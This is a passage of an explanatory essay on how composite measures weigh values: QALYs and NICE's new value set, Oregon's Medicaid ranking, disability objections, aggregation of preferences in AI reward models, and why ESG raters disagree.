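| Other conditions, life extended | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, life not extended | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

In the middle group, the cost per QALY fell in seven cases and rose in four. Every cancer medicine looked better value, while every medicine that only improved quality of life looked worse. Medicines in the last group treated conditions such as migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis.

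The questionnaire, the interview method and the statistical model all changed between the old value set and the new one, as did the public, and Biz and colleagues could not separate their effects. The difference between the sets is therefore not enough to show that the British public now cares more about survival and less about symptoms. The two sets rank some pairs of health states in opposite orders, so a treatment that moved a patient from one state to the other would count as a benefit under one set and a harm under the other.

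The rejected 2018 set offers another check, since it also used the 5L. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (2026) applied both 5L sets to the same answers from a national health survey. Average scores for the whole population were nearly identical, at 0.891 with the new set and 0.885 with the older one. But among people who called their own health very bad, who are the most likely to need an expensive medicine, the averages were 0.243 and 0.313.

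*Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, notes that the interviews ask people to think about their own lives. Their answers may not show what they want the health service to prioritise. When researchers ask how the health service should treat people near the end of life, many respondents favour better quality over more time, but the new value set tends to push decisions towards more time.

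### How NICE adopted it

NICE decided early on that the effect on particular medicines should not determine whether it adopted the new values. Its plan for the change, *EQ-5D-5L value set* (2025), called the re-run of past decisions "an educational exercise". A good argument for this is that if NICE chose a measure based on which medicines would benefit, every company would have a reason to lobby for a different one.

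The same plan ruled out a review of the threshold in response to the new values, which is harder to defend. In a blog post for NICE, *Better data for better decisions*, Cooper promised that NICE would go on calculating cost-effectiveness in the same way. The formula is the same, but the new values make the QALY a different unit, and the care that new medicines displace has to be valued in that unit too. If that care mainly keeps people alive, the NHS produces more QALYs per pound than it appeared to under the old values, and the threshold should be lower. If it mainly relieves symptoms, the threshold should be higher. Ministers raised the threshold in 2026, but for other reasons.

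NICE opened a consultation on 15 April 2026 and, according to its *Modular updates 2026* report, closed it on 27 May. It published two impact assessments, one of which was the study by Biz and colleagues. NICE cautioned that the 59% increase came from only 11 decisions, and that most of those medicines added so few QALYs that a small price cut could greatly reduce the ratio. It said it did not expect a significant loss of access to such treatments, but outsiders cannot check this because NICE relied on confidential price discounts.

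The other assessment covered severity. NICE multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7 if patients lose enough of their expected future health to a disease. With the 1.2 multiplier, the 0.5 QALYs in the earlier example would count as 0.6, and the cost per QALY would fall from £32,000 to about £26,700. A new value set could therefore change both the measured benefit of a medicine and the measured severity of the disease it treats. In practice the effect through severity was small, and the multiplier fell in only two of the 57 decisions examined.

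On 27 August 2026 NICE confirmed that it would adopt the new values, as Lamb (2026) reported in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* for the trade association of British drug companies. The association had analysed 71 appraisals itself and warned that patients could lose access to some medicines. Its members have an obvious interest in the result, but its analysis agreed with NICE's about which types of medicine gain and lose. In April, NICE had proposed using the new values only for evaluations that start after it updates its manuals, and not reopening old decisions just because the values had changed. For some time, two similar medicines may therefore have recommendations based on different values for the same state of health.

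### A number with a decision attached

Unlike the social indicators, the QALY provides a common unit. A NICE committee can compare a migraine medicine with a cancer medicine, even if it discusses them at different meetings, because it judges both by cost per QALY. The Swedes left such choices to voters, but NICE has to make dozens of them a year, and they are too specific to decide well by general election.

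To influence spending, the QALY also needed a decision process that used it. Companies want to sell to the NHS, a NICE committee has to give them an answer, and the NHS in England must normally fund a medicine within three months of a positive one. NICE recommends about 70 treatments a year, 91% of those it evaluates. People in the White House would have read the reports of Mondale's proposed Council of Social Advisers, but no decision would have had to wait for them.

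The number can still matter despite that high rate, because companies can lower their prices to meet it. In the £32,000 example, the company could calculate before the committee meets that a discount reducing the extra cost from £16,000 to £12,500 would bring the medicine down to £25,000 per QALY, the bottom of the current range.

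## Whose values set the weights

A company can lower its price to meet a cost-effectiveness threshold, but patients cannot change the value that a formula gives to their state of health. Someone has to choose that value, and people disagree about what it should be. Weights are a minor cause of disagreement between ESG raters, but in health care they can determine who gets treated. One hope behind a single index is that calculation can settle the dispute, and the state of Oregon tested this in 1990.

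### Oregon's list

Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, from people below 58% of the federal poverty line to everyone below the line. To pay for the expansion, the state planned to rank medical services by cost-effectiveness and cover as many as it could afford, starting from the top. A state commission held 11 public hearings and 47 town meetings and ran a telephone survey before it drew up the ranking, according to *Priority setting in health care*.

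The commission ranked 709 pairs of conditions and treatments, such as pneumonia and antibiotics. Surgery for two potentially fatal conditions, appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, ranked about the same as dental caps. Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, report that the commissioners found such rankings counterintuitive and never sent the list to the legislature.

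Ranking treatments by cost per QALY can conflict with most people's priorities. Suppose one treatment costs $100 and yields 0.01 QALYs, and another costs $10,000 and yields one QALY. They rank equally because both cost $10,000 per QALY, but most people would fund the second one first.

David Hadorn, a physician, argued in 1991 that better data would not have saved the list. He blamed the "rule of rescue", the ethicist Albert Jonsen's 1986 term for the urge to save people in immediate danger of death. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* quotes a passage in which Jonsen called this urge morally significant but also "more instinctive than rational".

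Other researchers blamed the survey questions. In one study, people rated life with a small, mostly painless cyst on the hand at 92 out of 100, where 0 was as bad as death. Taken literally, this means that removing about 12 cysts does as much good as saving a life. People also give different answers when asked about numbers of patients. Someone might place a condition halfway between death and full health, which implies a value of 0.5, but prefer saving 25 lives to curing 100 people of it, which implies a value above 0.75.

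Baron and Ubel tested another explanation. They asked 70 people online to rate the benefit of 16 treatments, taking cost into account, and then showed each person a ranking based on that person's own ratings. Forty-seven wanted to change their ranking, and they tended to move expensive and highly beneficial treatments up, though only weakly: the average correlation between a treatment's cost and the wish to move it up was about 0.1. These people were objecting to the consequences of their own values, so disagreement between citizens cannot fully explain Oregon's trouble.

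### The federal refusal

The commissioners drew up a new list, moving many services by hand, but they still used the telephone survey. Oregon needed federal permission because the federal government pays part of the cost of Medicaid. In August 1992 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused, mainly because of the new Americans with Disabilities Act. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces his department's reasons.

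The department argued that the survey had turned stereotypes about disability into numbers. Oregon's commission had noticed that people who had lived with a health problem considered it less severe than other people did. The state's lawyers replied that the survey had little influence on the list. But by the state's own analysis, replacing every survey value with a constant 0.5 would have moved more than 120 services by at least 30 places, and one of them by 161.

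The department also objected to the adjustments the commissioners had made by hand, because they had given credit for "quality of life" and "ability to function". Oregon could have answered the complaint about stereotypes by surveying more disabled people, but no survey could answer this objection if it is wrong to give extra credit for restoring function.

The Clinton administration approved an amended plan in March 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Oregon Wins OK to Ration Medical Care*, the state would cover the first 568 items on the list and leave out the 120 below them. In return, it could insure 120,000 people in addition to the 240,000 who already qualified. So the ranking helped pay for wider coverage, but only after officials had overruled the original calculation.

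### The disability objection

The philosopher John Harris set out the ethical case against QALYs in *QALYfying the value of life* (1987), before Oregon began ranking treatments. He accepts QALYs as a way to choose between treatments for one patient, but not between patients. A woman who prefers one healthy year to three years in severe discomfort has not agreed that a stranger should get the healthy year while she dies.

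His argument about disability runs roughly as follows:

1. A health service that ranks treatments by cost per QALY favours those that produce more QALYs for the same money.
2. A year with a disability usually counts for less than a year in full health.
3. Saving a disabled person's life therefore usually produces fewer QALYs than saving a non-disabled person who would live just as long.
4. The value of a life is mainly its value to the person living it, and a disabled person may want to go on living just as much as anyone else.
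5. A public service owes every citizen equal concern, so it must not give a disabled person's life lower priority for this reason.

Harris called the result "double jeopardy", since someone who has already suffered one misfortune is then less likely to get life-saving treatment.

*A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* (Lakdawalla and Doctor, 2024) gives an example in which a treatment raises the chance of surviving an illness from 10% to 100%. Survivors live for one period, which is valued at 0.8 for people without a prior disability and 0.4 for people with one. The treatment therefore gains 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 QALYs for a patient without a prior disability but only 0.36 for a patient with one, although it improves their chances of survival equally.

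Alan Williams, an economist who had helped develop the QALY, disputed the ethics of Harris's article in a short reply printed after it. He held that a health service should aim to improve life as well as prolong it. In his view, a given improvement in health should count equally whoever receives it, and the service should provide it unless doing so prevents a greater improvement for someone else. He argued that everyone has a duty to discriminate where necessary so that limited resources do the most good.

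Both men could say they were treating people equally, but they disagreed about what counts as the same improvement. The QALY treats disabled people unequally if the improvement is another year of life, but it gives everyone's gains the same weight if the improvement is an amount of health, measured in length and quality together. A more accurate QALY would not settle this, because they disagree about what it should measure.

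Harris's position has drawbacks too. He cited a BBC programme's estimate that £200,000 would buy 10 QALYs from kidney dialysis, 266 from hip replacements or 1,197 from campaigns against smoking. He feared that the formula would lead a health authority to abandon dialysis, and argued that the state should look for money in the rest of its budget, including defence, before letting anyone die. But a NICE committee needs a principle for sharing out resources that remain scarce, and Harris admitted that he had no satisfactory one.

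The objection also applies to some decisions more than others. NICE usually approves a medicine for everyone with a condition, so a wheelchair user with pneumonia gets the same antibiotic as anyone else. The danger is greatest when a medicine prolongs life with a condition that is itself disabling, because then most of the patients are in health states that have been given low values. *The QALY is ableist* discusses the extreme case, in which a state has a negative value and keeping a patient alive counts as a loss. Most people would give up some lifetime for better health, as defenders of the QALY point out, but this does not show that a patient in a state with a negative value would rather be dead.

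### Weights for the severely ill

NICE has tried to address some of these concerns by adding weights to the QALY. Under a 2008 rule, a health gain could count for about 1.7 times as much if a medicine extended life by at least three months for patients with less than two years to live. NICE later found limited evidence that the public wanted to prioritise patients at the end of life, and stronger evidence that people wanted to favour the severely ill in general. In January 2022 it switched to severity weights.

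The 1.2 multiplier applies when patients on current care stand to lose at least 85% of the QALYs that other people of their age and sex can expect, or at least 12 QALYs. The 1.7 multiplier applies when they stand to lose at least 95%, or at least 18 QALYs.

A difference of one percentage point in the share of expected QALYs that patients lose can change the verdict on a medicine. Suppose a medicine for patients in their seventies costs £20,000 more than current care and adds 0.5 QALYs. People that age have too few expected QALYs left to lose 12, so only the percentage matters. If they lose 84%, the cost per QALY is £40,000, which is above NICE's current range. At 85% it falls to about £33,300, within the range, and at 95% to about £23,500, below it.

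NICE chose these numbers, not the public. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues explain in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* that NICE set them so that the average decision would get the same weight as under the old rule and the change would cost the health service nothing overall. This worked, since the average weight was 1.116 for older decisions, recalculated under the new system, and 1.125 for decisions made after 2022. Four of the paper's six authors work at NICE, but they had access to confidential data that outsiders lack.

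Keeping the total constant meant some patients would lose priority. Of the older decisions that met the end-of-life rule, 91% would still have earned extra weight, but for most the weight would have been only 1.2. The change became controversial when NICE turned down Enhertu, a drug for advanced breast cancer that about 1,000 women might have received. NICE blamed the price and said nobody could presume the drug would have received the higher weight under the old rule.

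In 2025 NICE commissioned a public dialogue in which 30 people discussed severity for up to ten hours. They preferred the new system to the old one, but could not agree on a definition of severity and found the cut-offs and multipliers arbitrary. Some asked for a sliding scale. A separate survey, *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?*, found that the public would start giving priority at a much smaller loss than NICE does, and that the priority peaked at a loss of around 65%. According to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026), a larger study of public preferences began its main phase in January 2026 and should report by the end of 2027, almost six years after the weights came into use.

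Severity weights only partly answer Harris's objection. In Lakdawalla and Doctor's example, giving disabled patients the highest weight and the others no extra weight would raise the disabled patients' gain from 0.36 to 0.61, still less than the others' 0.72.

### Counting every added year equally

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American non-profit that assesses drug prices, has a more direct remedy. *Cost-Effectiveness, the QALY, and the evLY* describes its "equal value of life years" measure, which gives every year of life that a treatment adds the same value, whoever the patient is. That value is 0.851, the average quality-of-life weight for American adults. Improvements in quality of life during years that patients would have lived anyway count as they do in a QALY.

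This removes the difference that Harris objected to, but it also discards useful information about quality of life during the added years. Suppose two drugs for the same disease each add two years of life. Patients spend those years at a quality of 0.8 on one drug and 0.4 on the other, perhaps because of side effects. Both drugs score 2 × 0.851 = 1.7 for the added years, although every patient would prefer the first.

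The measure can also contradict itself by favouring whichever of two treatments is new. Say treatment A gives 20 years at 0.9 and treatment B gives 22.4 years at 0.8. If A is the current treatment, B scores (20 × 0.8) + (2.4 × 0.851) = 18.04 against 18 for A. If B is the current treatment, A adds no years, so ordinary QALYs apply and A scores 18 against 17.92 for B. Such cases should be rare, because one treatment must extend life while making it noticeably worse.

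*Logical Inconsistencies in the Health Years in Total* examined ICER's measure and a similar one in a choice between three treatments, and advised decision makers to avoid both measures. The second measure can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a preference between two options should not depend on whether a third is available. A reply, *Logical Inconsistencies With Expected Utility Theory May Align Better With Patient Preferences*, suggests that patients' own preferences may not follow this principle either.

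### American restrictions

Congress has dealt with the dispute mainly by restricting the QALY. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using a QALY threshold to decide coverage. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate the prices of some drugs but, as Lakdawalla and Doctor note, prohibits the agency in charge from setting those prices using standard QALYs or other methods that discriminate against elderly, disabled or terminally ill people.

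Axios' *House approves ban on disputed measure for valuing treatments* (2024) reported that a divided House of Representatives voted in February 2024 to ban QALYs across federal health programmes. The bill did not become law. A new bill, introduced in June 2025, would prohibit QALYs and similar measures in coverage and payment decisions from January 2027. It would apply to Medicaid and federal employees' insurance as well as Medicare, and states could not obtain waivers. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *HR3864*, listed two cosponsors and no recorded votes as of May 2026. In Oregon, a state House committee had by February 2024 backed a bill to remove QALYs from the state's own list.

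Disability advocates do not necessarily object to comparing costs and benefits. The National Council on Disability's *NCD Letter to Center for Medicaid and CHIP Services* (2022) says people have misunderstood them on this point, and recommends less discriminatory methods. But officials who stop using the QALY still have to decide how much a longer life is worth compared with a more comfortable one. If they publish no weights, critics will find it harder to see what they decided.

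### Patients or the public

The usual argument for using the general public's values is that the public pays for the health service and anyone may need it. *Valuing health directly* objects to NICE's reliance on people who have to imagine the health states. Several participants in NICE's dialogue also wanted the values to come from patients, especially for rare conditions.

People with disabilities often rate their lives higher than outsiders expect. One reason is that they adapt, learning to manage and finding other things to enjoy. They may also mean something different by quality of life. *Preference-based measures of health-related quality of life in congenital mobility impairment* reports that young wheelchair users mention achievement, independence and the ability to adapt, which standard questionnaires don't explicitly measure. The gap between patients' and the public's ratings also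 varies. For example, people disabled from birth tend to adapt better than those who become disabled later, so no single correction would suit both groups.

Using patients' values instead of the public's would not always help patients, because it can make a cure look less cost-effective. Suppose the public values life with a condition at 0.5 and people who have it value it at 0.7, where full health is 1. A medicine that lets them live four more years with the condition gains 2.0 QALYs by the public's value and 2.8 by theirs. A medicine that cures the condition for four years also gains 2.0 QALYs by the public's value, but only 1.2 by theirs. If each medicine costs £60,000, using patients' values lowers the cost per QALY of the first from £30,000 to about £21,400 and raises that of the cure from £30,000 to £50,000.

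A charity that campaigned for the use of patients' values could make it harder to get a cure approved, because patients who have adapted to a condition may rate their health higher than the public would, which reduces the measured benefit of curing it. These patients may also have lowered their expectations, so a high rating does not prove that they would gain little from treatment. Neither patients nor the public have all the relevant knowledge, and choosing which group to ask is a political decision.

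### The voting rule inside a reward model

Developers of AI systems face a similar choice when they train a reward model, though they may not notice it. The people who compare answers have different values, but the reward model usually gives each answer a single score. The standard method assumes that if answers a and b have scores u(a) and u(b), people choose a with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

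Training adjusts the scores to best fit the recorded choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that if data are unlimited and every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, the scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often, on average, it beats the others.

Suppose 55% of people rank answer A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A.

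| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to B. Fitting the formula to these choices gives scores of about 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C. The reward model would predict that people choose B over A about 63% of the time, but only 45% do. A single score per answer cannot reproduce both the unanimous preference for B over C and the narrow majority for A over B.

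B may still be a sensible choice, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% rank A last. But developers may apply this voting rule without having decided that it is fair. The result also depends on which answers they include. If they leave out C, A wins by 55 to 45, so the ranking breaks the same independence principle that caused problems for the alternatives to the QALY.

People can also exploit this. If A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 45% and C's rises to 50%, while A stays at 55% and wins.

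Pairwise choices also don't record how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from the information and 20% gain ten. The average user gains 1.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving the information out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from pairwise choices alone, even with unlimited data. In the time trade-off, people at least say how much life they would give up.

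They also tested a real dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both kinds of choice scored a harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of cases designed to trick a chatbot. The rate was 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness choices, but that model did no better than chance at picking the more helpful of two ordinary answers.

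Their remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, which shows where people are likely to disagree. When they judged answers by the bottom of the range, one version preferred the harmful answer in only 13% of cases, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. This rule worked well for dangerous requests, but it gives the harshest critics something close to a veto, which may make it a poor rule for questions about politics or religion.

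### Asking the public about AI

Some developers have asked the public about values more directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The organisers favoured rules with support across different groups of voters, so the most divisive proposals dropped out. About half the ideas in the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's principles at the time.

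Researchers then trained one small model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics. Anthropic did not adopt the whole list for its products, but in 2024 it used one principle from the project, encouraging respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models.

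OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people from several countries in 2025 and compared their preferences with its Model Spec. It found broad agreement and revised some of the passages where the public differed, but left others alone. In both projects, the company decided which of the public's opinions would change its models.

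## Why ESG raters disagree about the same company

ESG ratings come from a competitive market, whereas a drug company that dislikes NICE's verdict cannot get a second one from a rival. *Peer Groups Matter* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the number of ESG raters worldwide at more than 140 in 2022. Two raters can easily rate the same company very differently, because they make different choices at nearly every step.

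### From company reports to a single score

Raters rely heavily on companies' annual filings and sustainability reports, and add news stories and data from governments and campaign groups. ERM's *Rate the Raters 2025* (2025) notes that some raters require companies to send in data, while others collect public information and invite the company to review it. Only 12,900 of about 44,000 listed companies published sustainability information in 2024, though they made up 91% of the value of the world's stock markets, according to OECD figures in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Corporate Sustainability* (2025).

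The rater then chooses subjects, such as climate change or product safety, and indicators for each. Companies often report the same thing in different forms. One might give a total of 40 workplace injuries, and another a rate of two injuries per million hours worked. To compare them, the rater has to find out how many hours the first company's staff worked. If they worked 20 million hours, the two companies have the same injury rate.

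Many of the figures raters need are missing, and raters fill the gaps differently. Tayan's *ESG Ratings* reports that MSCI appears to assume the company is average for its industry, while FTSE Russell assumes the worst, partly to encourage disclosure. On a scale of 0 to 100 with an industry average of 50, a company that published nothing about its water use would get 50 under MSCI's rule and 0 under FTSE Russell's.

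Finally, the rater weights the indicators, usually compares the company with others in its industry, and publishes a grade. MSCI's grades run from AAA to CCC. Other raters use a scale up to 100, where 100 means the best performance or the highest risk, depending on the rater.

Raters sometimes revise old scores as well. When Refinitiv changed its method in 2020, it also rescored past years, and the median score fell by 18%. Shares in highly rated companies had beaten the market under the revised scores but not under the original ones. Buying those shares would therefore look profitable in a test on the revised scores, but nobody could have followed that strategy at the time because those scores did not exist yet.

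### Harm to the world and risk to the company

Raters also differ about what the grade should measure. It can measure a company's effects on workers, customers and the environment, or the risk that social and environmental problems pose to the company's profits.

Ranking companies by the harm they do can give the opposite order from ranking them by investment risk. Suppose a chemicals firm pollutes a river in a country where nobody will fine it, and a hotel chain pollutes very little but owns dozens of buildings on a sinking coast. The chemicals firm does more harm, but the hotel chain may be the riskier investment.

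Tayan finds that most raters have adopted the second meaning, while most individual investors probably have the first in mind. In the best-known case, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that MSCI's ratings measure the world's potential impact on the company and its shareholders, and MSCI did not dispute this. Its chief executive conceded that ordinary investors who buy funds built on the ratings do not understand the distinction. Other raters say they measure something else. ISS, for example, says it measures environmental and social impact. Two raters can therefore both assess a company correctly and still give it different grades.

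### How large the disagreement is

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) provides the most detailed comparison. It uses ratings from six raters: MSCI, Sustainalytics, S&P Global, Moody's ESG, Refinitiv and KLD, an older American rater that MSCI had bought. It also uses the 709 indicators behind those ratings. The main analysis covers the 924 companies that all six rated in 2014.

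A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. Raters agreed most about the environment, where the average was 0.53, and less about social matters (0.42) and governance (0.30). Another rater could score a company in Sustainalytics' top tenth below average, so an investor might struggle to tell a leader from an ordinary company.

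Critics often contrast this with credit ratings, which assess how likely a borrower is to default. Berg and colleagues give a correlation of 0.99 for credit ratings, which they calculated for illustration by converting the letter grades in a 1998 study to whole numbers. Kim and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* comparison in which one ESG rating explained only 13% of the variation in another, against 82% for credit ratings. Those figures correspond to correlations of about 0.36 and 0.91. The difference between ESG and credit ratings is large in both cases, though its size depends on the data.

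However, credit raters have an easier job. Borrowers either default or don't, so everyone can eventually see which rater's forecasts were better. Companies also report their debts and profits under accounting rules that have converged over a century. No later event shows whether a company's "true" ESG score was 60 or 75, and companies have much more freedom over what they report about ESG. ESG raters disagree more than credit raters do, but that doesn't show they are worse at their work.

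### Scope, measurement and weight

Berg and colleagues divide the disagreement into three parts. Scope divergence arises when one rater covers a subject that another leaves out, such as lobbying. Measurement divergence arises when both cover a subject but score it differently, such as when one judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases workers bring. Weight divergence arises when raters attach different importance to the same subject.

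In an invented example, two raters score the same company:

| | Rater A: score × weight | Rater B: score × weight |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 80 × 0.6 = 48 | 40 × 0.4 = 16 |
| Labour | 50 × 0.4 = 20 | 50 × 0.4 = 20 |
| Lobbying | not covered | 20 × 0.2 = 4 |
| Total | 68 | 40 |

Rater A's total is 28 points higher than rater B's. A's emissions score is 40 points higher, which at B's weight of 0.4 makes 16 points of measurement divergence. A also gives emissions 0.2 more weight than B does, which on A's score of 80 adds 16 points of weight divergence. Lobbying adds 4 points to B's total and nothing to A's, so scope divergence contributes −4. The three contributions add up to the gap, 16 + 16 − 4 = 28.

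This split depends on the order of calculation. If the measurement step uses A's weight of 0.6 instead, measurement accounts for 40 × 0.6 = 24 points, and the difference in weights, now applied to B's score of 40, accounts for only 8. The total is still 28, but measurement now looks three times as important as weight.

To avoid choosing one rater's weights over the other's, Berg and colleagues estimate a single set of shared weights, w*, that fits both raters' results as well as possible. If C is a rater's score for a category and w is its weight, the gap between raters a and b is the sum of three parts:

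- scope = the sum of C_a × w_a over categories that only a covers, minus the sum of C_b × w_b over those that only b covers
- measurement = the sum of (C_a − C_b) × w* over shared categories
- weight = the sum of C_a × (w_a − w*) − C_b × (w_b − w*) over shared categories.

With shared weights of 0.5 for emissions and 0.4 for labour, the example would split into 20 points for measurement, 12 for weight and −4 for scope.

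Real raters do not use matching categories, so the researchers first sorted the 709 indicators into 64 categories of their own, such as water and corruption. They averaged each rater's indicators within a category, then estimated the weights that best reproduced its published ratings. The estimated formulas explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in each rater's scores. The researchers also rescaled the scores so that the average company gets zero. In the invented example, a poor mark for lobbying raises B's total, but after rescaling it would lower the total.

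To summarise the gaps across all the companies, they used the variance of the gap, a measure of how widely it varies from company to company. Each part's share is

share = Cov(gap, part) / Var(gap),

where Cov is the covariance, which is large when the part tends to be big and positive for the same companies as the whole gap. The three shares add up to 100%. A share can be negative if one part tends to offset the others.

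| Pair of raters | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |

The pair of KLD and MSCI departs furthest from the average. The two raters belonged to the same company and probably drew on similar data, so they had less reason to measure the same subject differently, but they covered different subjects. MSCI also scores how relevant each issue is to a particular company, which increases its scope divergence from all the other raters because none of them did this explicitly. In the ten pairs that do not include MSCI, the average shares are about 67% for measurement, 23% for scope and 10% for weight. MSCI's unusual design therefore contributes a lot to the 38% for scope.

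Weight accounts for only a small share of the disagreement, even though raters have very different priorities. KLD's three most important categories were climate risk, product safety and executive pay, while those of Moody's ESG were diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. Changing the weights has little effect on a company's rating if the rater gives it similar marks in most categories.

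The line between the categories is also partly a matter of convention. In the invented example, if B stopped covering lobbying and moved lobbying's weight to emissions, its weights would match A's exactly, so B's decision about scope caused all of the weight divergence.

Measurement and scope are hard to separate for a similar reason. Sustainalytics had 21 indicators for supply chains and S&P Global had three. If those indicators covered different aspects of supply chains, the method would count the difference as measurement, although one could also call it scope. Berg and colleagues note that if they had compared only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap between raters, and scope would have explained all of the disagreement. Using a broader set of categories from an accounting standards body raised measurement's share to 60%. A different statistical method made scope as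 important as measurement. The exact percentages are therefore less secure than the finding that weights matter least, which held in these checks.

Some of the measurement divergence is plainly error by one rater or another. Whether the same person is both chair and chief executive is public record, but the raters' scores for it had a correlation of only 0.59. The correlation was 0.92 for membership of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary code for businesses. Sustainalytics' and Moody's ESG's scores on lobbying were negatively correlated, so companies that scored well with one tended to score badly with the other.

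### The rater effect and peer groups

Berg and colleagues found that when a rater gives a company a high score in one category, it tends to give that company high scores in other categories too. They call this the rater effect, which psychologists know as the halo effect. It makes averaging several ratings less effective for an investor than it would be if the differences between raters were random mistakes, most of which would cancel out.

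A well-run company may really be good at many things, but then every rater should notice. The researchers therefore first accounted for which company and which category was being scored, which together explained 47% of the variation in category scores. Adding each rater's general view of each company raised this to 62%, and the increase of 15 percentage points is the rater effect.

One possible cause is that analysts specialise in companies rather than subjects. An analyst who admires a firm's safety record may then read its vague statement on human rights generously. S&P Global suggested to Berg and colleagues that the questionnaires some raters send to companies could be another cause. These raters do not allow a good score for any question left blank, so a company that skips much of the form scores badly on many subjects. The researchers did not establish which explanation is right, and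 they left open whether raters also have financial reasons to adjust scores.

Raters also disagree about which companies to compare. Refinitiv places British American Tobacco in food and beverages, while MSCI places it in tobacco. Even raters that agree on the industry may include different companies in it. In 2014, S&P Global's tobacco group had nine companies and MSCI's had 36. If a score depends on rank within the group, it can rise or fall without any change in the company's conduct.

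Kim and colleagues simulated ratings from figures that both Refinitiv and S&P Global held for the same companies. When they kept measurement differences small, peer groups explained about 30% of the disagreement over industries' average scores. Peer groups mattered about half as much as measurement when the measurement differences were large. For individual companies, though, disagreement over industries explained less than 5% of the variation in ratings, about a fifth as much as the raters' differing views of particular firms.

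### More disclosure, more disagreement

The OECD's *Behind ESG ratings*, a 2025 study of more than 2,000 metrics from eight major rating products, gives some reasons to doubt that raters would agree if companies simply published more. A summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *Behind ESG ratings*, reports that the products used between 1 and 47 metrics for greenhouse gas emissions, and that one product used 28 times as many metrics for corporate governance as another.

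A longer list of metrics is not necessarily better, because a single reliable figure for tonnes of emissions may be more informative than dozens of questions about climate policy. Of the metrics, 68% covered companies' self-reported policies and activities, and only 30% covered results such as emissions, accidents or pay gaps. Electronics Watch's *The limitations of ESG data* (2025) reports that more than 80% of the metrics for labour and human rights relied on companies' own accounts of what they do. The OECD did not study how raters weight and combine the metrics, so its counts do not show how much each subject affects the final grade.

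In *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019) tested whether raters agree more when companies disclose more. They examined ratings of 5,637 companies by MSCI, Thomson Reuters (whose ratings later became Refinitiv's) and Sustainalytics between 2004 and 2016. Raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. The result held when the researchers controlled for size, since larger companies disclose more and might be harder to rate for other reasons. It also held when they followed the same company over time. When countries and stock exchanges made disclosure compulsory, disagreement about the affected companies rose compared with disagreement about others.

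Their explanation is that raters use similar rules of thumb when a company discloses nothing. Suppose two raters both assume that a company with no published safety data has an average record, and score it 50. The company then reveals that it had three injuries per million hours worked, down from five the year before, in an industry where the average is two. One rater raises the score to 70 for the improvement, and the other lowers it to 35 because the injury rate is still above the industry average. They now disagree by 35 points, even though both have more information than before.

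This cannot be the whole explanation, because some raters, such as MSCI and FTSE Russell, have different rules for treating missing disclosures. Christensen and colleagues also found that the result came more from environmental and social matters than from governance, and suggested that investors have a more settled idea of good governance. But Berg and colleagues found that raters agree least about governance. A settled idea of good governance may stop new information from widening the disagreement without removing the disagreement that already exists.

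The form of disclosure seems to matter as well as the amount. In *ESG Reporting Divergence*, Cheng, Lou and Yang (2023) found that raters disagreed more about American companies where the companies' reports differed more from one another. Compulsory disclosure may therefore increase disagreement if each company can choose its own format, and a common format might reduce it.

### Whether disagreement is a defect

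In an article for investors, Christensen and colleagues call the disagreement "highly problematic" because the ratings can mislead people who rely on them. Berg and colleagues say the disagreement also weakens companies' reasons to improve. A firm that spends money to cut its water use may get a higher rating from one rater but not from another, and a board that ties the chief executive's pay to one rating may reward changes that other raters ignore.

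These arguments assume that raters should agree. Azarmsa and Shapiro challenge that assumption with a mathematical model in *The Market for ESG Ratings* (2026). In the model, two raters sell information to an investor who cares about two unrelated subjects, such as pollution and labour. Each rater can put all its effort into one subject or divide it between both.

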